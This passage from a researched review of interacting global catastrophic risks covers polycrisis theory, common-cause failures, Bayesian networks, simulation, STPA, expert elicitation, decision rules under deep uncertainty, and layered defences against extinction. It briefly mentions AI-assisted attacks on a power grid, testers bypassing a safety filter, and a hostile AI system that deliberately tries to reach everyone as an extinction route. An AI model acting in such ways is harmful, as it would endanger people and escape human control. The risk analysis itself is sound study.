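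The objection is convincing for a single plant or airline, but it is harder to extend to the world economy, because no manager sets the economy's safety goals and nobody can rehearse its collapse. Central banks and health agencies, however, run exercises for their own parts of it.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

People sometimes call several crises at once a "perfect storm", as if they had coincided by chance. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, argue that global crises increasingly share causes. They identify three long-term trends: human activity has grown very large relative to the Earth's resources, societies have become more closely connected, and their technologies and institutions have become more alike. These trends encourage three processes, which usually occur together:

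- In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds slowly until it exceeds a society's capacity to cope, and the society changes abruptly.
- In "simultaneous stresses", two or more pressures act on the same society.
- In a "ramifying cascade", a crisis spreads from one system to others.

Whether a society survives several stresses can depend on how they combine. A society that can cope with ten units of stress can withstand one stress of four units and another of five if they simply add together, because the total is nine. If each makes the other a quarter worse, the total is 11.25 and the society fails.

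Homer-Dixon and colleagues are especially concerned about recovery. In the past, a society in crisis could usually draw on food, money and knowledge from places that the crisis had not reached. If every society is part of one tightly connected system, there may be no unaffected place left to send help. The network models above don't include this possibility because they don't model outside help at all.

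In *Global Polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2023) extended this work to explain how crises become entangled. As Arnscheidt and colleagues summarise it, a polycrisis is a set of global crises whose causes are entangled in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish slow stresses from the sudden triggers that turn them into crises. In wheat farming, for example, depleted soil would be a stress and a drought the trigger.

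Both theories are better at describing crises than at predicting them. Homer-Dixon and colleagues illustrate their theory with the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009. These examples fit the theory well but cannot show that such crises are becoming more common. As a fairer test, they propose that researchers list every crisis of the past century that fits a fixed definition and look for changes in frequency, type and severity.

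### Arnscheidt and colleagues' framework

Arnscheidt and colleagues apply these ideas to global catastrophic risk, using roughly the same 10% threshold as the Global Challenges Foundation. They avoid the term "existential risk". Their framework consists of hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Latent risk is dormant now but would become active under other conditions, such as after a collapse.

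Vulnerability is a property of a system, while amplification is a process that begins once a hazard strikes. A dry forest is vulnerable before a fire starts, and the spread of flames from tree to tree is amplification. Arnscheidt and colleagues do not treat exposure and response as separate components, and they count some responses as amplification, including export bans that push up food prices.

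Some researchers argue that most of the worst hazards come from within the global system, because people and organisations profit from creating them. For example, 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels and similar sources. Vulnerability can grow in the same way. A company that keeps no spare stock saves money and can undercut its rivals, but it adds to a risk that everybody shares, because a single interruption can stop a whole industry if every company does the same.

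Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three sources of rising vulnerability:

- **Interconnection.** The number of air passengers doubled from two billion in 2000 to four billion in 2019, giving infections more ways to travel. Trade in food has also grown substantially.
- **Lost diversity.** The world relies on a few staple grains, and a few countries and companies dominate their production. If one of these fails, there are fewer alternatives.
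- **Dependence on technology.** Most people now need industrial farming, with its fertiliser and machinery, to stay alive. If older methods are forgotten, people cannot easily return to them, a concern that David Manheim has also raised.

All three also bring benefits. Trade can make up for a local crop failure, and industrial farming feeds billions of people. Arnscheidt and colleagues claim that these trends protect people against small shocks while making a global catastrophe more likely and potentially worse.

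### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The evidence for this claim is mostly indirect. Figures on air travel and grain production show that the suspected causes of vulnerability have grown, but they don't measure how much harm a given shock would do. The link between these causes and greater harm comes largely from theory, and results from Watts and from Korkali and colleagues show that additional connections can make a network safer.

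Some trends suggest that the world has become more resilient. Famines have killed far fewer people in recent decades than in much of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, even as the food trade has grown, and scientists can now identify a new virus in days. But this record consists mostly of local and moderate shocks, so it cannot show whether the world has become less vulnerable to severe global ones. Closer connections between systems could help them absorb smaller shocks better than before while making them more likely to fail together in a severe one.

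The claim that overall vulnerability to very large shocks is rising is plausible, but nobody has shown it. A good test would compare the effects of equally large shocks at different times, and there have been too few large shocks for that. Global exposure to a pandemic isn't new, since influenza spread around the world in 1918 without air travel. Vulnerability also depends on the hazard, so the world could be better prepared than it was a century ago for a crop failure but worse prepared for the loss of electricity.

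### The financial crisis, COVID-19 and the Suez Canal

There is better evidence that the modern world can amplify a shock. In the 2008 financial crisis, falling US house prices caused losses on risky mortgages. Banks around the world held investments based on these mortgages, and lenders could not tell which banks were in trouble, so they became reluctant to lend to any of them. Banks that needed cash sold assets, which lowered prices and caused further losses. In 2009 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, compared an early estimate of the mortgage losses, about $250 billion, with an expected loss of world output of $4.7 trillion, which is nearly twenty times as large.

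The feedback stopped when central banks lent huge sums and governments guaranteed or bought stakes in failing banks. World output shrank slightly in 2009 and grew again in 2010. The rescue depended on governments still being able to borrow when banks could not. If lenders had also lost faith in the major governments, the crisis could have spread much further.

COVID-19 did far more direct harm. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died than normal in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population. That is roughly one-fiftieth of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite the spread of the virus through transport networks as an example of amplification, but the economic effects are a clearer one because all infectious diseases spread. Closed borders and workplaces put healthy people out of work, and disrupted supply chains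 contributed to a shortage of computer chips that held up car production.

The systems that keep people alive still worked during these disruptions. Farmers harvested a record cereal crop in 2020, most food trade continued, and vaccines were available within a year. A deadlier virus might have kept farmers, drivers and power-station workers at home, so the pandemic is weak evidence of how well those systems would work in a worse one.

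In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, ran aground and closed the Suez Canal for six days, costing billions of dollars in lost trade. Other vessels waited or sailed around Africa until tugs and dredgers freed the ship. The delays spread to ports and factories but did not set off a series of further failures, because the goods were late rather than lost and a longer route was still open.

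## Methods for assessing interacting risks

Analysts have several methods for tracing how one failure might lead to another. A long power failure that disrupts the food supply is a useful example for comparing them, because nearly every step between the farm and the kitchen uses electricity. Warehouses need it to keep food cold, filling stations need it to pump diesel into lorries, and most shops cannot take card payments without it. When Europe was short of gas in 2022, British officials asked food industry leaders how a blackout that winter would affect supplies, according to Farmers Weekly's *Defra assesses food industry impact of winter power cuts*.

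| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | A first failure, and the chance that each later safeguard fails | The probability of each possible ending |
| Fault tree | A bad outcome, and the failures that could cause it | The probability of the outcome, and the sets of failures that are enough to cause it |
| Bayesian network | Causal links, and the probability of each event given its causes | Probabilities that change as news arrives |
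| Cross-impact analysis | Experts' views on how events affect one another | Events that are likely to occur together |
| Causal loop diagram | People's knowledge of what affects what | A map of the feedback |
| Simulation | Equations and data | The course of a disaster over time |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A map of who controls what | Decisions that could be dangerous, and rules to prevent them |
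| Expert elicitation | Separate judgements from several experts | An estimate, or a range of estimates |
| Scenario exercise | An opening situation | Storylines without probabilities |

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a failure and works forwards. Suppose a country's grid has a 2% chance of collapsing in the next ten years. Engineers might not restore it within three days (50%), food warehouses might then run out of fuel for their generators (40%), and the government might fail to hand out emergency food (25%). Each probability assumes that the earlier failures have already happened, so the analyst can multiply them:

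0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.001

The chance of a severe food shortage by this route is one in 1,000. The other branches of the tree lead to milder outcomes, such as a blackout that the warehouses' generators outlast.

A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes, which the analyst joins with "and" or "or". *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) lists what each type of infrastructure depends on. A substation, for example, needs a working phone mast and electricity from either thermal or renewable power stations. In a fault tree, the substation fails if the mast fails or if both thermal and renewable generation fail.

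Trees are easy to criticise, which is a strength, because each step is a separate claim that somebody can dispute. They are poor at showing feedback. Phone masts and substations depend on each other, so each could keep the other out of action, and a tree cannot show that loop. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries. They suspect that trees alone are too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve economic and political interactions as well as broken components.

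### Common-cause failure

Fault trees can also be wildly optimistic about safeguards that share a weakness. Suppose a food warehouse has three backup generators, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01³, or one in a million. But suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a flood has disabled all three. The flood then accounts for a tenth of each generator's failures, and the other failures are still independent:

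P(all three fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

This is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the first answer.

| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

If the generators fail independently, adding a third makes the warehouse a hundred times safer. When the calculation includes a flood that could disable all of them, the third generator reduces the risk by only about 7%, and a fourth adds almost no protection. Moving one generator upstairs would help more. In March 2011, the tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant left only one of its 13 emergency diesel generators supplying power, and three reactors melted down.

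Engineers measure this problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes that disable the whole group. The three generators have a beta factor of 10%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values where components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Even with a beta factor of 1%, all three generators would fail together about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

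The beta factor is often partly a guess, because engineers usually have plenty of data on how often a component fails but very little on how often several fail together (*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, 2013). *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes how nuclear assessors grade a system on eight features and convert the grades into a beta factor. The result ranges from 0.1% for the best possible grades to 30% for the worst, so the assessors' opinions can change it by a factor of 300.

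Using different kinds of equipment makes shared failures less likely, but *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) warns that it never rules them out. For example, a flood that reaches a diesel generator may also reach the batteries beside it. Once analysts have identified a shared cause, they can add it to a fault tree with software such as the program in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015). That paper gives the example of debris from a burst aircraft engine striking several parts at once.

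Dismissing a joint disaster because several small probabilities multiply to a tiny one assumes that the failures are independent. A common cause can make them dependent, but it does not always make them interacting failures in the sense that matters for P(direct | E). If one flood knocks out the grid and every generator, a single hazard was enough to cause all of the failures.

### Bayesian networks and cross-impact analysis

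In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws an arrow from each event to the events it affects, and then gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose a region has a 10% chance of a severe storm in a given month. A storm raises the chance of a long power failure from 1% to 20%, and the chance of blocked roads from 2% to 30%. Shops run out of food only if both happen:

P(both) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.6%

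Over all months, the power fails 2.9% of the time and the roads are blocked 4.8% of the time. Multiplying those figures gives 0.14%, less than a quarter of the true risk of both happening at once, because the calculation leaves out the storm that causes both.

People can also use the network to update their estimates from partial information. If the power has failed and nobody has yet reported on the roads, the chance that they are blocked rises from 4.8% to 21%, because the power failure is evidence of a storm. An emergency manager could then send out snowploughs or chainsaws before anyone reports a blocked road.

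In a Bayesian network, an event with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 probabilities, and for rare disasters most of them would be guesses. A standard network also cannot contain a loop. *IIVA* (2022), a method for assessing infrastructure, includes power stations that need water for cooling and water pumps that need electricity. To represent this mutual dependence, an analyst has to copy the network for each day, so that Monday's power affects Tuesday's water and Tuesday's water affects Wednesday's power.

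In cross-impact analysis, experts provide similar information in a simpler form. They estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change the chances of the others. Their estimates are often inconsistent. Suppose a panel gives a 5% chance of a long blackout in the next ten years and a 10% chance of nationwide panic buying. It also gives panic buying an 80% chance if there is a blackout and a 10% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of panic buying should then be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%, so the panel has to revise at least one of its estimates.

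Ten events require 90 judgements about pairs, which is manageable, but these judgements are not enough to determine what happens when three events coincide. A blackout and a drivers' strike might each double the chance of a food shortage. Together they might multiply it by four, or by twenty if the strike stops fuel from reaching the generators.

### Feedback and simulation

A causal loop diagram shows feedback within a system. In the blackout, empty shelves frighten people into buying more, which empties the shelves faster. If shops respond to the shortage by rationing purchases, they create an opposing loop that slows it. People with different jobs often draw these diagrams together, and a shop manager may know about a loop that an electrical engineer would miss. The diagram does not show which loop is stronger, so a government cannot use it to predict whether rationing would stop the panic.

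A simulation adds the quantities. Suppose shops hold three days' worth of food and the blackout reduces deliveries to 40% of normal. If customers buy as usual, stocks fall by 0.6 days' worth each day and run out after five days. If they buy twice as much, stocks fall by 1.6 days' worth each day and run out in less than two days. Much of the food is then in people's homes, so a model that counted only shop stocks would overstate the shortage for some families and understate it for others.

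Ivanov (2022) simulated blackouts and supply chains and found that customers' unpredictable behaviour could be one of the main influences on the damage. Other main influences were how long the blackout lasted, how it spread between regions, and whether suppliers and transport failed at the same time.

Simulations can also find weak points that are not obvious. *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* (2022) compares the loss of a large slaughterhouse with the loss of a supermarket chain's distribution centre. Without the slaughterhouse, most districts lost very little supply, and none fell below the critical level. Losing the distribution centre could leave a large part of the population critically short, because one centre often supplies all of a chain's shops in a region.

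*Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) simulated a heatwave and a cyberattack on New York State's electricity network. Neither harmed other parts of the economy by itself, but together they cost the economy $2 million, or $120 million in the most severe version, about 2.7% of the state's daily output. These are minimum estimates, and they are still tiny compared with the losses in a global catastrophe. But testing the two threats separately would have shown no damage to the wider economy.

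The result of a simulation depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about substitutes. Standard economic models measure an industry's dependence on electricity by how much it buys, but a bakery may spend little on power and still be unable to bake without it. Some modellers therefore assume that output stops completely wherever the power fails, as *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) explains. This assumption overstates the loss for a bakery that has a generator.

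In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) simulated how losing electricity would affect the food supply. Their model links food supply to the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. They concluded that if a cyberattack on the US grid took weeks or months to repair, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if the food were shared fairly. They also considered a nuclear weapon exploding high above the country, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that could destroy electrical equipment over a huge area and lead to famine if repairs took a year.

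Blouin and colleagues checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and judged that it predicted the effects well. Few models of this kind have passed such a test. But the worst of those blackouts lasted about a week, in a country already short of food, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model would predict the eleventh month of an American blackout. By then people would have planted gardens, moved away, fought over supplies or found ways to run lorries without the grid, and the relationships in the model might no longer hold.

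### Failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. For example, if fuel depots follow an order to supply hospitals first and the hospitals take all the diesel, food lorries stop even though nobody has made a mistake and nothing has broken.

An STPA analyst first names the losses to avoid, such as people going hungry, and maps who controls what and what information they receive. The analyst then asks how each decision could cause harm. For example, a grid operator deciding when to reconnect a city might never do it, might do it too early and overload the grid again, or might cut the city off again before the warehouses have cooled down. For each error, the analyst looks for reasons a sensible person might make it, such as a gauge that shows yesterday's demand, and writes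 rules to prevent the error.

The method covers management and communication, which fault trees tend to neglect. However, it gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of possible errors without showing which ones to spend money on first. It also needs somebody in control of the system, such as the operators of a power grid. Nobody runs the world's food trade as a whole, so an analyst could only map the many governments and companies that each control part of it.

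### Expert judgement and storylines

Where data are missing, analysts ask experts. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates separately and often anonymously, read one another's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The experts can be practitioners as well as scientists. *Food supply chain resilience model for critical infrastructure collapses*, for example, uses focus groups and interviews with executives of smaller companies in Puerto Rico to plan how food could keep moving when infrastructure fails.

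A combined estimate can depend on the method used to combine experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of a year-long blackout at 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The ordinary average is 0.37%, about eight times the geometric mean of 0.046%. The highest estimate largely determines the ordinary average, while the geometric mean gives equal weight to each expert's order of magnitude. Repeated rounds of questioning don't help if all the experts have read the same mistaken paper, which is a common-cause failure among experts.

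In ParEvo, a method designed by the evaluator Rick Davies, participants write branching storylines together without assigning probabilities. To use it for a blackout, an organiser would write an opening paragraph in which the grid fails, and each of ten participants would add a short continuation. As ParEvo's website explains, the participants then read all ten, and each picks one storyline to continue. After several rounds, some storylines have many branches and others have ended because nobody chose them. The participants or outside experts then discuss what the storylines imply.

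The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge says it first tried the method internally in June 2021. CEDIL's *The collaborative exploration of alternative futures* describes a later exercise in which 11 experts wrote about how people might manage or mismanage the risks of biotechnology research over the following four years.

In a storyline, cash machines might fail, shopkeepers might give credit only to people they know, and newcomers might go hungry. An engineer drawing a fault tree would probably not think of that sequence. But a vivid storyline can seem more likely than it is. Counting the storylines that end in famine also doesn't give the probability of famine, because participants continue the storylines they find interesting, which has little to do with how likely they are.

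### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees, fault trees and estimates of uncertainty. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the method to cover AI systems, including harm that spreads indirectly through society. They start from the premise that an AI system has no list of components with known failure rates and may fail in ways its designers never considered.

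Assessors begin with an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to other systems and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace possible paths to harm, both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In a fairly direct path, an AI system with detailed knowledge of computer security might help somebody send unauthorised commands to a power grid, causing a long blackout. In a systemic path, AI-generated misinformation might slowly erode trust in public institutions until those institutions made worse decisions.

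Assessors look for indirect paths by working through a list of ways harm can spread or grow. For example, small biases in medical diagnoses could add up across millions of patients. If hospitals all adopted similar AI models, the same error would appear in all of them.

Assessors then break each path into steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

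Assessors can use test results to help estimate the likelihood of some steps in a scenario. If testers bypassed a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. For the whole scenario, assessors choose a broad band of likelihood and one of six levels of severity. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and estimate again, then use the highest remaining estimate in the final result.

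Taking the highest estimate guards against complacency, but Wisakanto and colleagues also use the highest-scoring scenario to summarise each part of the assessment, which can hide risk that comes from many scenarios together. If a system had 100 independent ways of causing the same disaster, each with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 10%, but the summary would still show 0.1%. Assessors also produce a table counting the scenarios at each level, so an attentive reader could notice the problem.

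Wisakanto and colleagues leave the most difficult interactions for later work, including failures that affect several AI systems at once and networks of overlapping paths. They say that their estimates may not be perfectly reproducible and that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to check. Experts in other industries liked the approach, but the tool was still in early testing at publication, and the team reported no case in which it had predicted or prevented a failure.

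### Track record

The best evidence about these methods comes from nuclear power, where people have used them for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined event trees and fault trees to estimate that a reactor core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting each year. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years. At the estimated rate, about 0.7 cores would have melted in that time, but at least five did. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American designs and three of the five cores melted in the same accident at Fukushima. But Fukushima is also a reason to distrust the low estimate, because a shared cause disabled safeguards that had seemed independent.

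The same study was better at finding weaknesses than at estimating the total risk. It concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident four years later involved both, and regulators then used the method much more.

Regulators in several industries have adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which Wisakanto and colleagues treat as evidence of its success. Adoption shows that regulators find the method useful, but not that its probabilities are right. Aircraft engineers have to show that some catastrophic failures have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. These calculations are not the only reason flying has become extremely safe, because engineers also investigate every crash and correct what caused it.

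Prevention is particularly hard to demonstrate. Britain had none of the blackouts its officials had considered for the winter of 2022–23, but that does not show whether their planning was sensible or unnecessary. *ParEvo*, an article on the storyline method, lists identifying an exercise's longer-term effects as one of three challenges in evaluating it, and proposes methods for dealing with each. Nobody has published a fair comparison in which teams used different methods on the same system and then waited to see which failures happened.

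Researchers can test only parts of an existential risk model. They can check how fast shops empty in a real blackout, or how often backup generators fail together, but no past event can confirm a figure for the whole path to extinction.

### Simple or complex models

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk*, a chapter based on their 2021 paper, that leading researchers on existential risk have mostly ignored these developments in risk assessment. They think researchers should ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction in a given state of the world, taking account of vulnerabilities, responses and cascades. They object to adding up a hazard's predicted effects and asking whether the total would kill everyone.

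Cremer and Kemp think the usual approach also favours speculative dangers. A researcher can tell a complete story about a technology that doesn't exist yet because no evidence contradicts it, whereas claims about climate change have to fit the data. And if researchers assume that dangerous technologies are inevitable, they have little reason to study who builds them or how people might stop building them. As a counterexample to this inevitability, Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War. An international ban in 1976 seems to have curtailed further research.

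This criticism is partly convincing, because the generators show how badly an estimate can go wrong when an analyst leaves out one connection. The point about speculation is weaker. A new technology can be dangerous before anyone has data on it, and a method that gave priority to well-documented risks would underestimate that danger. Cremer and Kemp also say that a complex assessment will be more accurate, but they don't show this, and a model with more parts gives its builder more chances to make errors.

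In his reply to Futerman's 2022 talk, Ord wrote that everyone knows the truth is more complicated than any model, so the useful question is whether extra detail adds enough accuracy to outweigh its drawbacks. One drawback is overfitting, in which a model matches past events so closely that it includes their chance features and predicts the next event badly. Complex models are also harder to use and explain. A simple model can produce a clear result that someone else can check in a few minutes, whereas the benefit of a complex model may be better intuitions that its builder struggles to pass on.

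Ord's rule is to add complexity only where it corrects a clear fault. The shared flood example meets that standard because one extra number changes the answer a thousandfold. Another participant's example, the finding that New Zealand's food depends on imported fuel, arguably meets it too. The rule works less well for events that have never happened. Analysts usually discover a model's faults when its predictions fail, but they will never be able to do this with a model of human extinction. They can instead add a plausible connection and see whether the result changes by more than the existing uncertainty. If it doesn't, the simpler model is good enough for that purpose.

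Studying how risks interact can make a risk look smaller, as it did with geoengineering. Cremer and Kemp warn that if a disaster such as a nuclear war stopped people from reflecting sunlight away, the Earth would warm rapidly and the effects would probably be catastrophic. Futerman studied the combination of nuclear war and geoengineering and found the outcome much less clear. Soot from burning cities would cool the planet just as the end of geoengineering warmed it, so he thought it more likely that geoengineering would slightly moderate the effects of the war.

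The philosopher Adrian Currie makes a more general argument for using many methods. He compares research to a landscape in which the peaks are important discoveries. Researchers can exploit the peaks they already know or look for new ones, and he thinks existential risk researchers should explore more because they are unsure even which questions to ask. Futerman concluded from this that funders should support some work they personally expect to be a dead end. This is a good reason to fund more than one approach, but it doesn't show how much money the alternatives should get.

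### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Uncertainty is "deep" when analysts don't know or cannot agree on how likely outcomes are, how actions lead to them, or how to value them. Existential risk often involves all three problems. Cremer and Kemp argue that expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is least reliable under these conditions. A large enough imagined loss can dominate the calculation, however small its probability. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to repay them by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. A victim who followed the calculation literally would hand it over. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility.

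A government can make reasonable decisions without agreed probabilities. Suppose it is choosing between backup power for food warehouses, which costs $3 billion, and emergency food stores, which cost $8 billion. The invented figures below are total losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the measure. "Regret" is how much more a choice loses than the best choice for the same situation.

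| Choice | No long blackout | Two-week blackout | Year-long blackout | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 500 | 250 |
| Backup power | 3 | 10 | 450 | 200 |
| Food stores | 8 | 15 | 250 | 8 |

A government that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose the food stores. This rule can be applied without probabilities, but it therefore leads to the same choice whether the chance of a year-long blackout is one in ten or one in a billion. Anyone could change the decision by adding a column for a more extreme situation, so somebody still has to judge which situations are plausible.

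An analyst can also calculate how likely the year-long blackout must be for the food stores to be a better purchase than backup power. Backup power is $5 billion better in the other two situations and $200 billion worse in the year-long blackout, so the break-even probability is 5 ÷ 205, or about 2.4%. Disagreement between experts affects the choice only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 2.4%. Experts who put the chance at 0.1% and 1% should both prefer backup power, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

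Another approach is to search directly for the worst case. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* models an attacker who chooses which parts of a network to disable and an operator who then keeps as much running as possible. This identifies the parts most worth protecting without estimating how likely an attack is. Accidental failures aren't chosen to do the most damage, so using this method to plan for them may lead to spending money on combinations of failures that would almost never occur.

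Precaution is harder to apply when every option is dangerous. Futerman encountered this problem with geoengineering, since both using it and allowing the planet to warm could contribute to a catastrophe. In such cases a government can take a small, reversible step, decide in advance what evidence would make it stop or go further, and watch for that evidence. It might store a month's food now and add more if attacks on power grids became common. This approach works for blackouts because countries can learn from small ones, but it offers much less protection against a danger that gives no warning before the damage is permanent.

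## The step from global catastrophe to extinction or permanent collapse

A cascade that stopped power, trade and food deliveries could kill a large share of humanity without being an existential catastrophe. It would be one only if everyone died, or if the survivors and their descendants never recovered. Much of the disagreement about interacting failures is about whether a global catastrophe would lead to either outcome.

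### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence between a danger and the end of the species:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, for example by keeping a dangerous pathogen inside a laboratory.
- Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. It includes quarantines and vaccines, and also preparations that people make in advance, so it is broader than the UN's emergency response.
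- Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. It depends on such things as stored food, isolated communities and the survivors' ability to rebuild.

To cause extinction, a danger has to get past all three:

p = c × g × e

Here p is the probability that the danger causes extinction within some period, such as between now and 2100. The first factor, c, is the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. If it does, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. With c = 0.1, g = 0.1 and e = 0.01, p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

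Suppose that distrust between governments doubles all three probabilities, because laboratories go uninspected, countries hide their outbreaks, and nobody shares food afterwards. The risk of extinction then rises eightfold, to one in 1,250, although distrust is not a hazard and kills nobody by itself. Even a weakness that raised each probability by only 26% would double the risk of extinction, so a risk factor can matter a great deal even if its effect at each layer is small.

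A probability close to one may be hard to reduce. A large asteroid, for example, does worldwide damage as soon as it lands, so g is nearly one whatever people do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food. For dangers that each of the three layers has a fair chance of stopping, they recommend dividing a large budget among the layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. Halving any factor halves p, so cutting e from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers p as much as cutting c from 0.1 to 0.05.

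The last factor, e, is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, and it can change which danger ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, a food and trade crisis has a 5% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and an engineered pathogen has a 0.5% chance. If e is one in 1,000 for the crisis and one in 20 for the pathogen, their extinction risks are one in 20,000 and one in 4,000. The crisis is then a fifth as likely as the pathogen to cause extinction, even though it is ten times as likely to cause a global catastrophe.

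Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider one danger at a time and leave out interactions between layers. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, could slow the spread of the disease but also slow research on a cure. They also leave out existential catastrophes other than extinction. One can include permanent collapse by adding u, the probability that a global catastrophe leaves survivors who never recover:

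probability of extinction or permanent collapse = c × g × (e + u)

If u were 0.05 and the other values stayed the same, the total would be six in 10,000. Five-sixths of that total would come from futures in which people survive in a much reduced state.

### Five ways to reach extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks by how they get past the last layer of defence. The final column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

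| Class | How it ends the species | Example | Could a cascade do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | The harm is everywhere that people are or could be | A burst of gamma rays from space | Only by releasing something that covers the planet |
| Vector | People carry the harm with them | A deadly disease with a long incubation period | Only with a suitable disease or other carrier |
| Agency | Somebody deliberately tries to reach everyone | A hostile AI system | Only if such an agent exists |
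| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | An asteroid's dust stops harvests for years | Yes, if the damage is worldwide and lasts long enough |
| Capability | Society loses an ability it needs for long-term survival | Civilisation collapses and a later disaster kills the survivors | Yes |

They call the first three classes "direct" because the catastrophe itself kills everyone. P(direct | E) uses a different test, under which an asteroid winter is direct if the impact was enough by itself.

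Most cascades spread through connections and don't reach people who lack them. A blackout cannot spread beyond the grid, and a banking panic does little to a village that grows its own food. To kill everyone quickly, a cascade would have to trigger something that can reach people without such connections. A series of industrial accidents might release a toxin into the atmosphere, but the toxin would have to be deadly and plentiful enough to kill everyone in every inhabited place.

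A pathogen is a single hazard, even though an epidemic is a cascade of infections. Hospital closures or failed border controls can make an epidemic worse, but the pathogen still has to reach island refuges and isolated peoples. An intelligent agent has an advantage over a virus because it can work out where people might hide. This class also includes someone who tries to reach everyone for another reason and kills them by mistake, for example through a worldwide medical programme whose product contains a slow, undetected poison.

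Interacting failures fit the last two classes better. Several kinds of environmental damage could together make farming impossible, or keep births too low to replace each generation. Loss of a capability is slower still, and might take hundreds or thousands of years to cause extinction.

The same hazard can belong to different classes. If a false alarm starts a nuclear war and the resulting nuclear winter starves everyone, the final step is loss of habitat. If people survive the war but never rebuild, and later die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided, the final step is loss of capability. The question of whether nuclear war could cause extinction therefore covers two quite different chains of events.

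Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, describe a study in which Tonn and MacGregor considered what would happen if one catastrophe followed another, and found it hard to reach extinction without one decisive event. Baum and colleagues find the reasoning compelling, but warn that unprecedented disasters are difficult to assess. Difficulty in imagining a route to extinction is also weak evidence about how likely that route is, particularly in poorly understood systems.

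### Who would survive a collapse?

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) examined whether the collapse of civilisation would cause extinction within about a generation in three scenarios. If half of humanity died but infrastructure and the climate were undamaged, she thought extinction exceedingly unlikely. If 90% died, infrastructure was wrecked and there was a nuclear winter, she still thought it very unlikely. If 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people, and the damage was similar, she thought it fairly unlikely.

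Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without counting damage to infrastructure or the climate. These are personal judgements, based on history, popular books and interviews with experts. She also left out the possibility of a second catastrophe, which matters most in an argument about interacting failures.

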